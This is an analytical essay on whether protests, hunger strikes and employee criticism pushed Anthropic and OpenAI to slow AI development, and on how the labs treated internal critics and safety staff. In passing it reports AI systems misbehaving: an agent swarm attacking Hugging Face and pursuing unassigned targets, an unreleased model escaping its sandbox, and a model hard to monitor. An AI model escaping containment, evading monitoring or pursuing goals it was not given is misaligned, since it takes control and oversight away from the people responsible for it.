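The warning label was by far the easiest demand for Anthropic to meet. The label would have had to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to gather resources or avoid being shut down, how long researchers had discussed human extinction, and how OpenAI's models came to hack Hugging Face that summer. Anthropic had already told investors something similar about the risk in a few lines of a share prospectus, but a notice on every product would have been much more visible. Callender planned to take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic agreed.

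Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked about the strike, which shows only that one outlet had no answer by its deadline. On December 2, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described Callender as being on the tenth day of the fast.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced on November 30

By then both Anthropic and OpenAI had made announcements that sounded a little like what protesters had been asking for.

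In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make its successors more capable. He argued that AI was overtaking people in one field after another, and that developers had to slow down enough to steer at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend), and Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted it. Reichstadter and Callender had both asked for a stop, but Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and he thought it could be built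 safely.

The same day, Altman and Brockman published their proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that AI should increase human empowerment, which was a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They wanted the labs to agree on a series of capability limits and to pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI argued the rules had to be shared so that cautious labs would not fall behind. OpenAI's post left out where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed, and what would happen to a lab that didn't.

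Anthropic's delay is a concession, whatever the reason for it. OpenAI's proposal called for future rules and did not by itself change what the company did, but OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced work earlier in the year.

### Did the protests cause the slowdown?

Callender began fasting one week before the announcements, but that timing is weak evidence that the fast prompted them. Campaigners had been protesting outside these companies on and off for more than a year, so almost any date Anthropic chose for a safety announcement would have come soon after some protest.

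Both companies had also started to slow down, or to argue for it, well before November. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported that 1,134 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei, signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately. On August 18, Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In its November post, OpenAI dated the pause to September and said it came "at a real competitive cost". Either there were two pauses or the accounts date the same one differently, but both link the decision to an escaped AI system.

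In September, Amodei had given two reasons for changing his mind, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of AI agents had pursued targets nobody had given them in the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's.

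Amodei also gave a late answer to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense then because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His reply addresses the letter's argument and suggests that, by his own account, he changed his mind more because of advances in the technology than because of the campaigners.

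Another reason to doubt that the hunger strike was decisive is that OpenAI made its proposal on the same day, although Callender was sitting outside Anthropic. Both companies had seen AI progress speed up and their own models misbehave, and they were watching each other closely. Those shared pressures explain the two announcements better than a protest outside one of the companies.

Protests and open letters may still influence labs more slowly. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) linked OpenAI's caution in September to security incidents, employee resignations and viral warnings from former researchers. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic that month was one of the most prominent resignations. Altman said that slowing down would be worthwhile to keep up confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to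 Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). A chief executive who worries about public confidence has some reason to care about protests, even if he never mentions them. Amodei wrote in his November essay that labs copy one another's safety practices once job candidates start choosing employers on that basis, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Campaigners could plausibly influence labs through any of these groups.

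Companies also have reasons not to credit protesters, since doing so might encourage more protests. The reasons that Amodei and Altman gave are therefore useful evidence, but not conclusive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. An industry-wide slowdown might suit whoever is ahead. That motive would explain the call for common rules better than it would explain a delay that Anthropic imposed only on itself. Internal records showing when Anthropic decided on the delay, and what its leaders were discussing at the time, would be much better evidence than the order of events.

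### Changes in image and changes in conduct

Research on older industries gives some idea of how companies respond to pressure. *Keeping Up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) studied 221 boycotts announced between 1990 and 2005. After a boycott was announced, the targeted companies made significantly more prosocial claims, which are public statements advertising a company's good works or commitment to accepted values. The increase was larger when the boycott attracted more media attention, and when the company already had a good reputation or a habit of making such claims. McDonnell and King concluded that companies use these claims to dilute bad publicity.

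The comparison with AI labs is loose, because a hunger strike by one or two people doesn't threaten sales the way a boycott does. The study also measured what companies said, so it can't show how often they gave in. Still, Anthropic closely matches the kind of company that responded most, because it has built its reputation on safety and talks about it often. It would be unsurprising for such a company to publish an essay about responsibility after a protest and change nothing else, so its actions are better evidence of concessions than its writing.

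Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that Anthropic's delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since the rest of the company's research would continue, though he thought his model slightly understated the effect. The 14-day wait looked more useful because, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wanted far more, starting with a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

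Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways outsiders can't easily see. OpenAI's May 2025 decision about its nonprofit is easier to interpret because two officials had the legal power to block the alternative.

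## How have labs treated employees who criticise them?

Employees know far more about a lab than protesters do, so it can't easily dismiss their criticism as ill-informed. But labs have other kinds of power over employees. Until May 2024, for example, OpenAI could take away former employees' shares if they criticised it.

### The exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a nondisparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company. They also had to keep the agreement secret. Much of their pay had come as equity, and the paperwork let OpenAI cancel equity they had already earned if they refused to sign or later broke the agreement.

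Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left in April 2024 without signing. He wrote online that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox on May 17.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper soon published company documents that made it harder to believe he hadn't known. Altman had signed incorporation papers that gave the company powers to take back equity, and Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign within 60 days or lose the equity. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the nondisparagement terms, except where both sides had promised not to disparage each other.

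That concession came much faster than most that campaigners have won. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to hurry, because it pays its staff largely in equity and needs them to trust that they will keep it. Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. In July 2024 one of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included nondisparagement clauses, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

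That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI labs asked for more in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They wanted the labs to promise not to retaliate against anyone who publicly revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. OpenAI's concession let former employees criticise the company, but they still could not publish internal documents that might support their criticism.

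Current employees also complained about what they could publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that research on the risks of artificial general intelligence had faced a "chilling effect" inside OpenAI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not comment. Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, a summary of reporting by Wired, says that at least two people on the economic research team later left over what they saw as censorship. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was turning into OpenAI's propaganda arm. Kwon then told staff in a memo that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects". The memo shows that Kwon, who also defended the subpoenas, had views about what researchers should work on. It doesn't prove censorship,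 since any employer decides what goes out under its name.

### Joshua Achiam after the subpoenas

Johnston saw the subpoenas as a continuation of the exit agreements. In a post that thezvi reproduced, he wrote that OpenAI had "once tried silencing their own employees with similar tactics". Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, said he was objecting to the subpoenas "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" and wrote that "this doesn't seem great". He warned that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

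Nothing visible happened to Achiam that month. At the end of October he appeared beside Kwon at an online event for OpenAI's community forum, where they explained the newly completed restructuring. In OpenAI's recording (2025), Achiam praised the new structure and defended the company's motives, saying, "Critics think we're not sincere, but we are in fact totally sincere."

By February 2026, OpenAI had disbanded Achiam's team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". In Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson described this as the kind of routine reorganisation that happens in a fast-moving company, and said the staff were doing similar work in their new roles. The spokesperson couldn't say where those roles were, or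 whether Achiam would have a team.

Some coverage overstated the team's importance to safety. Ropek described it as OpenAI's unit for AI alignment, apparently confusing it with a separate group of technical researchers. According to Data Phoenix, the team's job was to explain the company's mission to employees and the public, and to check that internal operations matched it. At the October event, the host credited Achiam's team with much of OpenAI's work with philanthropists, academics and forum members. Closing the team removed a group that was supposed to hold the company to its stated purpose, but not the people who tested models.

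In May 2026, Achiam testified for OpenAI in the Musk trial. He called the chief futurist job "my best attempt to have us fulfill the mission of OpenAI", according to a copy of The Verge's trial coverage on techyes. He left OpenAI in July, after nearly nine years. AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarises a report in Wired, says he told colleagues that no single incident had prompted his departure and that he planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major labs.

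None of these accounts links the end of the team, the new title or the departure to what Achiam wrote about the subpoenas. The reorganisation came four months after his post, and in between OpenAI chose him to present its most contested decision to the public. OpenAI also called him as a witness, which would be odd if it no longer trusted him. The loss of his team fits the company's habit of dissolving such teams at least as well as it fits a punishment.

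### Coxon and Hubinger at Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. His complaint was about safety, though he worked on pretraining. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. He accused both of racing towards AI that could improve itself.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a fuller version of Coxon's argument. Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers who could see the hazards kept going because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to continue.

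Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one.

There is no sign that Anthropic punished Hubinger or officially replied to Coxon. Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier the same month, but he did not give Coxon's resignation as a reason for changing his mind. Anthropic deserves credit for its tolerance, because the admission that it had no plan was awkward for a company about to sell shares. But Hubinger's criticism was fairly easy to tolerate, because his warning about extinction was close to what Anthropic tells investors and he defended the company's intentions.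 It would have been much harder to tolerate an employee who accused its leaders of bad faith or gave evidence against them to a campaign group.

His reply also shows that a senior researcher may be free to speak and still have little power. Hubinger could say publicly that the central problem in his field had no solution in sight, but his employer went on building more capable models.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

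On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The Journal later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). It identified neither the information nor the recipient.

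The three researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies a week later. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to audit the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

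Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. He said OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.

Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email, a matter unrelated to METR. She wrote that the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. She told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

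Balesni worked on preserving monitorability, or keeping AI systems' reasoning open to human inspection. According to the letter, he had the support of board members and executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to the letter, none of the three had leaked to The Information, which had published a story on September 1 about how hard OpenAI's new Astra model was to monitor.

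OpenAI replied that an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. This implies that the sharing was at least part of the case, although Forlini notes that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In an internal memo OpenAI gave TechCrunch, a research leader praised the three researchers' work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company agreed with the letter's requests for the future, including placing outside safety auditors inside OpenAI and keeping its models monitorable, but did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken.

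OpenAI responded to the substance of the researchers' recommendations but withheld the facts about their dismissal. Employers often don't say why they fired someone, for legal reasons and out of fairness to the person, but OpenAI had publicly accused three people of misconduct, and those people were asking for the details.

### Confidentiality or contact with outsiders?

Many of OpenAI's critics suspect that a lab under growing outside pressure starts to treat its employees' contacts with outsiders as a liability. The subpoenas, which covered nonprofits' messages with former OpenAI employees, lend this some support, as does the timing of the dismissals. All three researchers had posted in September about safety or the need to slow down. Less than three weeks before the news broke, Korbak had written that he was "very happy that I'm allowed to say" how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI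 did. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said it looked as if the company was "firing whistleblowers".

The ordinary explanation is that companies enforce confidentiality no matter who receives the information. OpenAI did so before it subpoenaed anyone, firing two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 over alleged leaks. By the autumn of 2026 it had more to protect. It was investigating a serious hack by its own models, and some details of the hack might have helped attackers. Someone had also just leaked information about its newest model. Nearly any employer would also investigate an employee who had opened an executive's email, even if she turned out to have a good explanation.

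It is unclear whether OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for leaking or for criticising it. He says the alleged leak was a safety planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after checking it for sensitive material. He had also sent the board a memo about weak security. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi relays his claim that OpenAI told him the memo was why he was being fired instead of warned. OpenAI later said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI used a confidentiality rule against a critic before most of the outside campaigns described here had begun, so those campaigns can't fully explain how it treated internal critics.

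METR is also a poor example of a hostile outsider, because it does not campaign against OpenAI, which had invited it in. If Korbak's account is accurate, he lost his job over a contact that his employer had arranged, which is more worrying in one way than a ban on talking to activists. The letter described the investigation as unprecedented and said that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". Either an honest or a careless employee could have overstepped in those conditions, and OpenAI might reasonably have stopped trusting either.

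The confidentiality explanation is sufficient if OpenAI's description of the misconduct is true, but the company has given outsiders no way to check it. The evidence for retaliation is mostly the timing and the researchers' own beliefs. To settle the matter, it would help to see the written policies, METR's record of what Korbak told it, or evidence of how OpenAI treats engineers and salespeople who share comparable information. OpenAI's future treatment of METR will also be evidence, because the researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict auditors' access.

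The dismissals probably made OpenAI's remaining safety staff more cautious, whether or not the company intended this, because employees who don't know which rule Korbak broke can't be sure they are following it. SB 53 offers limited help. It protects employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, but it doesn't cover conversations with outside evaluators.

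### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years. He explained why in The Atlantic on October 3, two days after the news of the dismissals. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). He wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where redundant systems stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He thought new rules alone would not be enough because the underlying problem was the culture. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) reports that he told NPR this culture "is broken".

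OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The reply was much less defensive than Kwon's posts about Encode, as it did not attack Robinson or suggest that a competitor was behind him. But it was too general to address his argument, because a company can add safeguards every month and still launch products too quickly for anyone to use those safeguards properly. OpenAI could have given a better answer by pointing out that it had just cancelled the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns and paused its most advanced training.

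Robinson complained more about a lack of power than about limits on his speech. He had a respected job, and OpenAI published the reports he worked on. But a report written for a launch may only describe the risks of a decision someone else has already made.

### Who left OpenAI in 2026

When Robinson left, OpenAI had been rearranging its safety teams for more than two years. It disbanded the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, in May 2024 after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, quit. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the AGI readiness team in October 2024 and Achiam's mission alignment team in early 2026.

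The biggest changes came in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left at the same time. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research division is less independent and so has less leverage to delay a product.

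The Financial Times then reported that at the end of the month OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this in a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agreed that senior staff in different areas now held these responsibilities, but disagreed about whether that still amounted to a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness for about five months, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

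Many executives outside safety also left, which weakens the case that the company was purging safety leaders. Fortune (2026) listed the departures of the heads of the Sora video app, the science division and business technology in April, the head of enterprise sales in June, and the chief executive of applications, Fidji Simo, in July. Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, announced their exits in August. Besides these seven, four leaders left from safety, ethics and related work: Heidecke, Achiam, Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Nobody has published how many senior posts each group had, so the two groups' rates of departure can't be compared.

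As OpenAI prepared to go public, an unnamed source told Axios (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*) that the company was overdue in removing the underperforming leaders who had left. That can't explain Simo's departure, which was for health reasons. Gizmodo joked about the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders, but found no direct evidence that the company had pushed Heidecke out to release products faster.

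Whom safety staff report to is better evidence of their power than the number of people who left. A head of safety who answers to a research executive can raise a problem early, as Chen wanted, but may have nobody to appeal to if that executive wants to launch anyway. In late September the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed employees' warnings. The same week, the company scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. In August it had slowed work on another model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a threshold the company called critical. Tests like those safety staff run can evidently stop a launch at OpenAI, but the company has not said who made the August decision, or whether anyone on the safety staff could have made it without an executive's agreement.
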